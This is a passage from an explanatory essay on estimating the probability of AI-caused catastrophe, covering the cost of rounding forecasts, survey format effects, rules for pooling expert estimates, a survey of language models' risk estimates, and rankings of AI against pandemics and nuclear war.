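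Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This removes the confusion, but nobody can observe the world both with and without the policy, so scoring the answer would again require reciprocal scoring or something like it.

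## Do rough, order-of-magnitude estimates carry information?

Someone who says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone rarely means 10% as opposed to 8% or 13%. Critics call such a figure falsely precise, because it looks like a measurement and the person giving it could not explain why it isn't 5% or 20%. Intelligence officials gave much the same reason for keeping numbers out of their reports. The economist John Maynard Keynes went further in 1937, writing that "we simply do not know" about some matters and have no scientific basis for calculating their probability.

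A speaker can answer part of the objection by calling her figure rough, but the detail in it may still be noise. Researchers can test this by rounding forecasts and scoring them again. If a forecaster scores just as well after every 60% and 70% is changed to 65%, her distinction between 60% and 70% carried no information.

### The cost of rounding

Friedman and colleagues ran this test on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They replaced each forecast with a coarser figure of the kind that official vocabulary allows. A verb such as "we judge" conveys only that a claim is probably true, which divides the scale into two bands. To match this, they changed every forecast below 50% to 25% and every forecast above 50% to 75%. They repeated the test with three bands, for low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried the seven official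 American bands, which are narrow at the ends, and seven bands of equal width.

They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding, question by question. If a group's average score on a question rose from 0.16 to 0.20, they counted a loss of 25%. The table gives the average loss.

| Group | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | Seven official bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
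| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in teams | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

Replacing forecasters' probabilities with verbs or confidence levels lost much of the information in them, and the best forecasters lost the most. The very large percentage losses for superforecasters need careful reading, though, because their scores were so close to zero, the best possible score, that even a small added error is a large percentage increase. A superforecaster who gives 3% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0009. Rounding that forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, about 70 times as much. On the median question, superforecasters' scores worsened by 142% with two bands, 55% with three and 1.7% with the official seven.

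The last column shows that a seven-step verbal scale with clear definitions reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%, so an agency whose analysts have ordinary skill would lose little accuracy by using one. But the calculation assumes that readers take each phrase to mean the exact middle of its band, and most readers of the IPCC's phrases did not. The 0.7% loss comes only from having seven categories, and misreadings would add to it.

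Friedman and colleagues also estimated how finely each person could usefully divide the probability scale. They rounded each person's forecasts into more and more equal bands until rounding no longer made the forecasts detectably less accurate. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bands, each about nine percentage points wide. Their regression gives about three and a half bands for an otherwise average person who is not a superforecaster. This measure errs on the low side because small losses in accuracy are hard to detect in a short record, and people who had answered more questions got higher figures. Working in a team and an hour of training in probability each raised the number of bands. Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting accuracy.

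Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, and suspected it was gut feeling. These results show that ten points is about the smallest difference a typical superforecaster can reliably detect, but Lowenthal may well be right about many other people.

### What the test leaves out

The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues divided the forecasts by how far ahead they looked and found similar losses throughout, but even the longest-range questions resolved before the tournament ended, whereas Evan Hubinger's estimate for human extinction covers a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether accuracy over one or two years is correlated with accuracy over five to eight once the questions about 2030 in its 2022 tournament resolve.

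The forecasters were also volunteers, and nobody assigned any of them to use words. The study therefore compares their numerical forecasts with rounded versions of the same forecasts, and someone choosing between "likely" and "very likely" might think about the question differently. Friedman and colleagues reply that analysts must already decide where a judgement falls on the scale to pick the right phrase. Analysts are supposed to work this way, but the former analyst who wrote in The Cipher Brief doubted that many do.

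A randomised experiment would have its own difficulty, because nobody can score "high confidence" without first guessing which number the forecaster had in mind.

### Estimates close to zero

Most sceptics' figures for AI catastrophe fall in the lowest of the seven equal bands, which runs from 0 to 14%. Rounding changed every forecast in that band to 7%. This gave superforecasters a median loss of 32%, larger than in any other band except the top one.

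For forecasters as a whole, rounding these estimates improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. The average Brier score got 3.4% worse, so the evidence is mixed, and Friedman and colleagues attribute the improvement to the people who were not superforecasters. Overconfidence may explain it. People who say 1% are sometimes badly wrong, and rounding their estimate up to 7% reduces the penalty when the unlikely event happens, especially under the logarithmic score.

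A listener who hears "0.5%" from someone with no forecasting record therefore has some reason to treat it as "low, probably under 14%". A superforecaster's 0.5% deserves more weight, at least on questions like those in the tournament. But the study doesn't show whether even a superforecaster can tell 0.5% from 0.05%, because both were rounded to 7%.

How much harm that rounding does depends on the true chance. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster reports *r*, her expected Brier score is

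*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is her expected score if she reports the truth, and the second is the penalty for reporting something else. When the true chance is 2%, an honest report scores 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and reporting 7% adds 0.05² = 0.0025, making the score about 13% worse. When the true chance is 0.1%, an honest report scores 0.001, and reporting 7% adds 0.069² = 0.0048, making the score nearly six times as bad.

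### Precision in odds

The lowest band wrongly treats seven percentage points as the same distance everywhere on the scale. Going from 50% to 57% multiplies the odds by about 1.3, while going from 0.1% to 7% multiplies them by 75. Equal bands are therefore too fine for most people in the middle of the scale and far too coarse at the ends.

Measuring precision in log-odds avoids this, because a forecaster then states it as a factor, as in "10%, give or take a factor of three". People often measure log-odds in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. The step from 1% to 2% is about one bit, and so is the step from 50% to 67%. A margin of two bits represents about the same precision at 10% as at 0.1%, whereas a margin of one percentage point on a small probability can be very ambitious or trivial, depending on the probability.

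An order-of-magnitude estimate rounds the odds to the nearest power of ten, such as 1 to 1, 1 to 10, 1 to 100 or 1 to 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 50%, 9%, 1% and 0.1%. Like the official scales, this one has few steps, but it distinguishes between small probabilities.

| True chance | Reported figure | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7%, the middle of the lowest equal band | 13% worse | 27% worse |
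| 2% | 1%, the nearest power of ten | 0.5% worse | 4% worse |
| 0.1% | 7%, the middle of the lowest equal band | 5.8 times as large | 9.5 times as large |
| 0.1% | 0.1%, the nearest power of ten | no worse | no worse |

For true chances below 10%, rounding does the most harm at about 3%, which lies halfway between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale and may be rounded to 9%. Even then, the Brier score is only 12% worse and the logarithmic penalty 21% worse. An estimate of "about 10%" therefore keeps most of its value even if nobody can distinguish 10% from 13%.

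All of this assumes that the speaker has picked the right power of ten. Someone who reports 10% when the true probability is 0.1% is off by two orders of magnitude, and she can't detect the error from the arithmetic.

### What "between 1% and 50%" rules out

Some people would not commit even to a power of ten, and would say only that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 50%. In odds, that range runs from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 1, a factor of 99. The CIA officials who used "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80% covered a factor of only 16. By this measure, the numerical range is much vaguer than the phrase.

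The range still has upper and lower limits, which the phrase lacked. A listener knows that the speaker rejects Jensen Huang's zero, the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, and Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95%. The listener cannot tell whether she is closer to Carlsmith's original 5% or Turner's one in three, so the range shows that she thinks AI is dangerous without showing how dangerous she thinks it is.

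Whether such a rough estimate is precise enough depends on the decision. It is enough for a minister who would fund a safety programme at any risk above 1%, but almost useless to one who would act only above 10%.

A listener who needs a single figure from "between 1% and 50%" also has to decide where the middle of the range lies. Friedman and colleagues point out that if every probability in a range is equally likely, the range is equivalent to its midpoint, which here is about 25%. The midpoint on the log-odds scale is odds of about 1 to 10, or 9%. The wording favours neither midpoint, so the speaker should add a best guess, as in "probably around 10%, and I'd be surprised if it were below 1% or above 50%".

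Geoffrey Hinton comes close to defending only a rough size for the risk, since he rejected 1% as "very foolish" but endorsed 10% only as "not an unreasonable estimate". Toby Ord gives a narrower margin, a factor of 3 either way, which turns his 1 in 10 for AI into roughly 3% to 30%. Both men claim to know little more than the order of magnitude.

### Percentages and "one in X"

An experiment on the public casts doubt on whether most people know even the order of magnitude of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates in connection with its 2022 tournament and described the results in the report released with its post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause it. The public's estimate for AI seemed sensible, since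 it fell between the 3% given by the tournament's experts and the 0.38% given by its superforecasters.

In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, many of them tiny, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

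| Event by 2100 | Median, as a percentage | Median, as "1 in X" | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, from 2% in one survey to 1 in 30 million in the other. The first figure is 6,000 times the respondents' chance of being killed by lightning, and the second is a hundredth of it. With 8.3 billion people alive, 2% implies 166 million expected deaths and 1 in 30 million implies fewer than 300. The final median forecasts of the institute's concerned and sceptical groups differed by a factor of only 167.

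The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which one changed the answers. Percentages may lead people to think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, and examples involving lightning and presidents may lead them to think of millions. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that many people simply mean "possible, but extremely unlikely" and pick a number that sounds that way in the given format, since 0.1% feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high. Another proposed separating the causes by giving the same tiny examples as percentages and everyday ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, in the "1 in X" form.

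Some respondents may also have misunderstood the second format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can take 1 in 700 to be likelier than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who made that mistake would have written a larger X to express greater fear. The paper advises communicators to give the same statistic in more than one format, and researchers could likewise ask for each estimate in more than one format.

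### Are experts immune?

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied to the commenters that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to using probabilities. The first commenter agreed, but noted that an effect smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be very large. If the format moved experts' answers by only four orders of magnitude, their 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, and news stories that quote the median expert would read very differently.

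There is evidence that AI researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers, sometimes asking for the year by which an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and sometimes for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both questions trace the same probability curve, so the answers should have matched, but the wording affected every prediction in the survey. This shows that expertise in AI is not enough to make someone's probabilities consistent, though because the questions were about dates, it does not show that the experts' 3% would collapse as the public's 2% did.

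In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the tournament's figures might be too high or too low, but still considered it important to record them.

A rough number is informative when it would come out roughly the same however someone asked for it. The public survey shows that not every number is better than none. A reader who took the public's 2% at face value would have been misled about what those people believed, and would have learned more from "possible, but I'd be surprised." Scott Alexander's student, who guessed that his computer had a 5% chance of breaking in a given month, was in a better position. He had seen plenty of computers, and if the instructor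 had asked "one month in how many?", he would probably have said about 20.

Anyone can run that check before publishing a figure by working out the chance as a percentage and then, a few days later, as "1 in X". Large estimates are less prone to the problem, since 10% and 1 in 10 are equally familiar. Building an estimate from steps also helps. None of Joseph Carlsmith's six steps had a probability below 40%, so he never had to judge a tiny chance directly. A sceptic's estimate of 0.01% is more prone to the problem unless she also shows how she reached it.

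Changing the answer format affected the public's view of how AI compared with other dangers far less than it affected their estimates of the size of any danger. AI accounted for two-fifths of the total extinction risk when people answered in percentages and half when they answered "1 in X", though these shares are only approximate because they are ratios of medians.

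## What is gained by pooling experts' numbers and ranking AI against other catastrophes?

People can't tell from their own estimates whether they are wrong by a factor of ten, but stating estimates as numbers allows two partial remedies. Researchers can pool many people's estimates, hoping that some errors will offset others, though people also pool verbal judgments in a different way. Researchers can also ask the same people about several dangers and rank the dangers by estimated probability. The ranking may be right even if every figure is too high.

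### Two advisers who both say "likely"

In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022, *Combining Probability Forecasts*) found that when two advisers each give an event a 60% chance, people typically average the figures and answer 60%. When both advisers say that the event is "likely", people more often conclude that it is "very likely", as if the second opinion added to the first. Teigen (2022, *Combining verbal forecasts*) found the same pattern with low probabilities. Two forecasts of 30–39% left listeners at 30–39%, but two advisers who said "rather unlikely" moved them towards "quite unlikely".

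Only a minority of people give a higher estimate than the forecasters they consult. Chicago Booth, Gaertig's business school, describes one study in which two financial advisers called a rise in a share price "rather likely", which was 7 on the participants' ten-point scale. More than 29% of the participants who heard this chose 8, 9 or 10, compared with roughly 10% of those who saw numbers.

Adding up opinions is also sometimes right, because a second adviser may know something the first does not. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people notice when this is the case. They asked 241 people to judge the chances of imaginary tennis pairs, whose players' skills were unrelated, using identical forecasts from two scouts. In some matches both scouts had watched both players, while in others each had watched a different player, so the second forecast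 added new information. Participants gave an estimate on a nine-point scale after each scout's forecast.

| | Average move towards certainty after the second scout |
|---|---|
| Scouts watched the same players | 0.22 points |
| Scouts watched different players | 0.38 points |
| Forecasts in numbers | 0.15 points |
| Forecasts in words | 0.45 points |

People responded to the quality of the evidence, but the wording made about twice as much difference. The effect of the wording was about the same whether or not the scouts had watched the same players. In a second study, where the scouts' forecasts differed slightly, words again moved people further on average but did not reliably increase the share of people who moved.

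If ten scientists call AI a "serious risk", a listener who counts their opinions will end up more worried than any of them, even though they may have read the same papers and talked to one another. If ten call a catastrophe "unlikely", she can end up calmer than any of them. If they all say 10%, most listeners will stay at 10%, which is about right when the scientists share their evidence and too moderate when they don't. With numbers, the listener can at least choose how to combine the estimates.

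### Five estimates and three answers

Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The three common ways of pooling them are:

- The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by five, which gives 66.1 / 5, or about 13%.
- The median is the middle estimate, 5%.
- The geometric mean of odds multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their product is about 0.00000006, and its fifth root is 0.036, or a probability of about 3.5%.

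The highest pooled answer is nearly four times the lowest, even though every rule uses the same estimates. Changing one estimate at a time makes the differences between the rules clearer.

| Rule | Original five | Lowest estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | Highest estimate rises from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |

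The arithmetic mean barely changes when an estimate falls from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, and three-quarters of it comes from the most worried person. That is sometimes appropriate. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging is correct when exactly one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. Suppose one engineer says that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a lorry, and another says one in a billion. If you think they are equally likely to be right, the chance is about 25%, which is too high to risk driving across. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in 32,000, which would greatly understate the danger.

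The median suits large surveys because a joke answer or a typing error barely moves it. This is because it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle one, so a panel's median is the same whether two of its members think disaster is nearly certain or are only slightly more worried than the person in the middle.

The geometric mean of odds gives very low estimates as much weight as very high ones. It also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose all five people see a test result that triples their odds. The geometric mean rises to 9.7% in either order, and the median is 13.6% in either order. The arithmetic mean depends on the order: it is 23% if they update first and 31% if they pool first.

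The geometric mean's weakness is that one expert can override all the others. If Jensen Huang joined the panel with his estimate of zero, the pooled probability would be zero whatever the others thought. If another expert then answered 100%, the result would be undefined, because the calculation would multiply zero by infinity. Such extreme answers occur in practice, as AI researchers have given estimates from 0% to 100% in surveys.

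Nobody can settle the choice between the rules by checking whether the catastrophe occurs, because all three figures are below 50% and so amount to a forecast of "no". Tammet and colleagues note that, in general, rules can agree on every yes-or-no decision at a 50% threshold while giving very different probabilities.

### The same evidence or separate evidence

None of the three rules can produce a figure above the highest estimate or below the lowest. If the panel members know different things, the right answer may lie outside that range. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who has seen one flip land heads should give a two-in-three chance that tomorrow's flip will too. If a second expert saw the same flip, their joint answer should still be two in three, but if the second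 expert saw a different flip that also landed heads, it should be three in four.

When people start from the same prior (their probability before they saw any evidence) and their evidence is independent, the correct rule is to multiply their odds and then remove the prior, which the multiplication has counted more than once. For two people, Tammet and colleagues give

pooled odds = first odds × second odds × (1 − *π*) / *π*,

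where *π* is the prior. Suppose two researchers both started at 1%, found separate evidence and arrived at 10%. The pooled odds are 1/9 × 1/9 × 99, or 1.22, which is a probability of 55%. Each of them had found evidence that multiplied the odds by 11, and together they had evidence that multiplied them by 121. If they had both read the same paper, the answer would still be 10%.

The prior matters even more than the evidence. If two researchers both start at 50% and separate evidence brings each down to 10%, their pooled estimate should be about 1%. It is hard to agree on a prior for human extinction, and the five-person panel's pooled estimate is very sensitive to it. Treating the five estimates as independent gives 85% if everybody started at 1%, and 0.8% if everybody started at 5%.

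Forecasting researchers often use a compromise called extremizing, which takes the geometric mean of the odds and then pushes it further from 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as a state-of-the-art method, and Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which it improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Multiplying the log-odds of the panel's 3.5% by 1.5 gives 0.7%. This assumes a starting point of 50%, which is reasonable for many tournament questions, but few people would start there for extinction. Pushing away from 1% by the same factor would instead raise the pooled figure to about 6%. Extremizing could therefore move an estimate of AI catastrophe in the wrong direction, even if it improves forecasts of elections.

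### Structured elicitation

Researchers who plan to pool judgements can control what the experts know when they give them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a procedure called the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert makes an estimate alone.
2. The experts discuss their estimates together.
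3. Each expert revises the estimate in private.
4. The researchers combine the revised estimates.

The first step prevents the most senior person from setting everyone else's starting point. The discussion lets people share evidence, which also makes averaging their estimates more defensible, because averaging is appropriate when everyone has seen the same evidence. For every quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. Asking for the extremes helps reduce overconfidence.

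Murray and colleagues tested their review process by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had altered along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and a subject with records of past attacks. It is doubtful that anyone could spot a falsified probability of extinction this way.

Dividing a risk into steps can also distort a pooled figure. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may have different mechanisms in mind, so the combined result describes no coherent scenario. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps. One expert thinks the first is 90% likely and the second 10%, and another thinks the reverse. Both put the catastrophe at 9%. Averaging each step before multiplying gives 50% × 50%, or 25%, which neither expert believes. Anyone pooling several people's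 answers to Joseph Carlsmith's six steps should therefore calculate each person's total first.

### What AI researchers answered

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked them to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", giving human extinction as an example of the worst.

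| Survey | Researchers who replied | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

The median stayed at about 5% over seven years in which AI changed enormously. Researchers may have already expected the progress, or they may use 5% as shorthand for "unlikely, but worth mentioning".

The 2023 survey also asked some respondents for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. A newspaper could accurately report either 5% or 16% as the researchers' pooled view. Neither figure shows how much they disagreed,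 so a pooled estimate should be reported with the spread.

The wording of the question changed the results. Another group in the same survey estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was higher, at 10%. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. Pooling doesn't remove this error, because the wording pushes most people in the same direction.

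Non-response is another problem. About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. Suppose 300 of 1,000 invited researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 24% of them reply, compared with 12% of the others. The survey would then receive 72 answers from worried researchers and 84 from the rest, so 46% of respondents would be worried, when the true share is 30%. The bias could run the other way if researchers who dismiss the danger are more likely to reply. Inviting more people would not remove the bias, because both response rates would stay the same.

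### When 241 language models agree

Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the direct question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, and the exercise cost about $35.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
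| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

If the models were independent judges, their average would be accurate to within about half a percentage point, which is better than any panel of people could expect to achieve. Kauk does not claim this accuracy and thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert surveys, and developers' choices in aligning the models. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

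Agreement is evidence for a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. Models that learned from much the same text would probably all give an estimate of about 10% whether the true risk was 1% or 40%, so their agreement is very little evidence about the risk, though it does show what people have written about it. Treating their answers as independent evidence leads to absurd results. If 241 independent findings each justified an estimate of 10% on its own, together they would make catastrophe practically certain to someone whose prior was 1% and practically impossible to someone whose prior was 50%.

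Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of a sample. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* people are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 241 models are worth 9.6 independent judges and the 1,321 researchers are worth 9.9. However large the sample grows, it can't be worth more than 1/*ρ*, or ten. Nobody knows the correlation for either group, but it is surely higher for the models, and researchers who attend the same conferences and read the same essays don't have a correlation of zero either.

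Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain by repetition alone. Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave the same best guess but a higher upper limit. More capable models may be better at assessing the danger, or they may have absorbed more of what worried people write. Newer models' estimates were also closer together than those of older models, which fits both explanations. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes.

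Few people are experts in both AI and a particular danger, so Murray and colleagues explore using language models as additional estimators, after checking them against human experts. This check is useful for cyber attacks, but adding language models to a panel on extinction would mostly repeat opinions the panel already has.

### AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

Several published estimates cover the risk from AI alongside other dangers. In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Toby Ord, who worked at the same institute, published his own estimates in 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts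 forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their figures. The table gives Ord's estimates and each group's median.

| Danger | Oxford conference: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1 in 10 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1 in 30 | 0.01% | 1% |
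| Nuclear war | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 19% | 1 in 6 | 1% | 6% |

In his table, Ord also gave 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity, 1 in 50 for other dangers from human activity, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and other environmental damage. His estimates for natural dangers were much lower: 1 in 10,000 each for pandemics and supervolcanoes, 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, and 1 in a billion for exploding stars.

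AI ranks first in all four columns, although the figures for it differ by a factor of 26. In three of the columns, the figure for AI is about five times the figure for nuclear war. In Ord's, it is 100 times as high, partly because he thought some people would survive even a full-scale nuclear war and rebuild.

These four rankings are not independent evidence. Ord and the organisers of the Oxford conference were colleagues, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are not typical scholars. The Oxford participants also gave weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) the same 5% as AI, but Ord's table doesn't list them. Evidently, one group of specialists can share a worry that another hardly mentions. The superforecasters' ranking is better evidence, because most of them had built their reputations on questions about politics and economics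 and had no professional interest in AI.

The ranking also depends on the size of the disaster. The Oxford participants gave AI a 10% chance of killing at least a million people by 2100, compared with 30% for nuclear war, 30% for an engineered pandemic and 60% for a natural one. But they considered AI the most likely of the four to cause human extinction. Covid-19 has since shown that a natural pandemic can kill more than a million people.

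In the tournament, a "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing one, AI 2.1% and engineered pandemics 0.8%. Experts ranked AI first at 12%, followed by nuclear war at 8% and engineered pandemics at 3%. Although superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, they thought AI was more likely to kill everyone.

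### Errors that change the order

An error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change their order. If Ord's general outlook led him to overstate the odds of every disaster thirtyfold, the odds for AI would fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 270, and those for engineered pandemics from 1 to 29 to 1 to 870, so AI would still come first. A real example is the survey in which changing the answer format cut the public's estimates of extinction by about six orders of magnitude but hardly changed AI's share of the total. This is the best argument for trusting rankings more than the figures behind them, and it applies even for people who distrust every probability in the table.

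Errors that affect only the AI estimate can change the ranking if they are large enough to close the gap between AI and another risk. AI's odds in Ord's table are 3.2 times those of engineered pandemics, barely more than the factor of 3 that he allowed for error in each estimate. If his estimate was too high by that factor for AI and slightly too low for pandemics, pandemics should rank above AI. His ranking of AI above nuclear war is much safer, because his figure for AI would have to be more than a hundred times too high, relative to nuclear war, for the two to change places.

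Some errors are likely to be specific to AI. The experts' figure for each danger came from specialists in that danger, so different people rated AI and pandemics. People often choose to work on AI risk because they already consider it grave, which may push its estimate up. Partial records of past outbreaks and near misses also limit how far estimates for pandemics and nuclear war can stray, and AI has no similar record. But the superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. If that led them to underestimate the danger too, correcting it would strengthen AI's place at the top of their list. It could also move AI above nuclear war in their ranking for the death of a tenth of humanity, where the gap was less than a factor of two.

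### Rankings without probabilities

People can rank dangers without giving figures, by voting for the ones that worry them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study NDTV reported, collected both figures and votes from 272 experts on AI risk. It covered 24 dangers from AI, but not pandemics or wars unconnected with AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds.

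For each danger they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. This gives a probability for each level and a mean severity between 1 and 5. Each expert also picked the three dangers that worried them most. The next table shows the five dangers with the highest mean severity if nobody takes extra precautions.

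| Danger | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Weapons and cyberattacks came first in the vote, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power and then disinformation. AI with dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. Overreliance on AI came eighth in the vote but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that voters may have chosen whatever was most prominent to them outside their own field, or may have cared about things that the severity scale missed. The comparison does not cleanly test numbers against votes, because everyone voted on all 24 dangers but rated only those in which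 they had expertise.

The vote can't distinguish a danger that many experts consider moderately bad from one that a few consider disastrous, because a tick counts the same however severe the voter thinks the danger is. Mean severity also loses this information. False information and dangerous capabilities have almost the same mean severity, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Readers most concerned about the worst outcomes therefore need the last column.

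Probabilities also let the experts show how precautions would change the ranking of risks, which a single vote on the most worrying dangers could not have done. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition at 16.6% without extra precautions and about 7% with practical, affordable ones. The same precautions lowered the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks only to about 12%. They had comparatively little effect on the estimate for environmental harm, which was also about 12% with precautions, so competition ended up well below it.

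A ranking doesn't show how likely any of the dangers is to cause a catastrophe. The 24 dangers could be in the same order whether the highest had a 21% chance of causing one or a 0.2% chance. Murray and colleagues value figures partly because they allow comparison with better-understood industries, which a ranking does not. Aviation rules in the United States, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

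The Delphi figures are still easy to misuse. Losses of more than $100 billion count as "catastrophic", and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The probabilities are arithmetic means, which a few very worried experts can raise, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the worst outcomes. Of 826 people invited directly, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered, who may be more worried than most. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 dangers at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Treating the dangers as independent would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the outcomes are probably correlated and the experts never estimated the joint probability.

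## Can an event without precedent be given a probability?

Pooling experts' estimates of AI catastrophe, or using them to rank AI against pandemics, makes sense only if the estimates have some basis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates have none. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways, by citing past cases, a trusted model of how the event would happen, or her own forecasting record. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

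### Past cases, models and judgement

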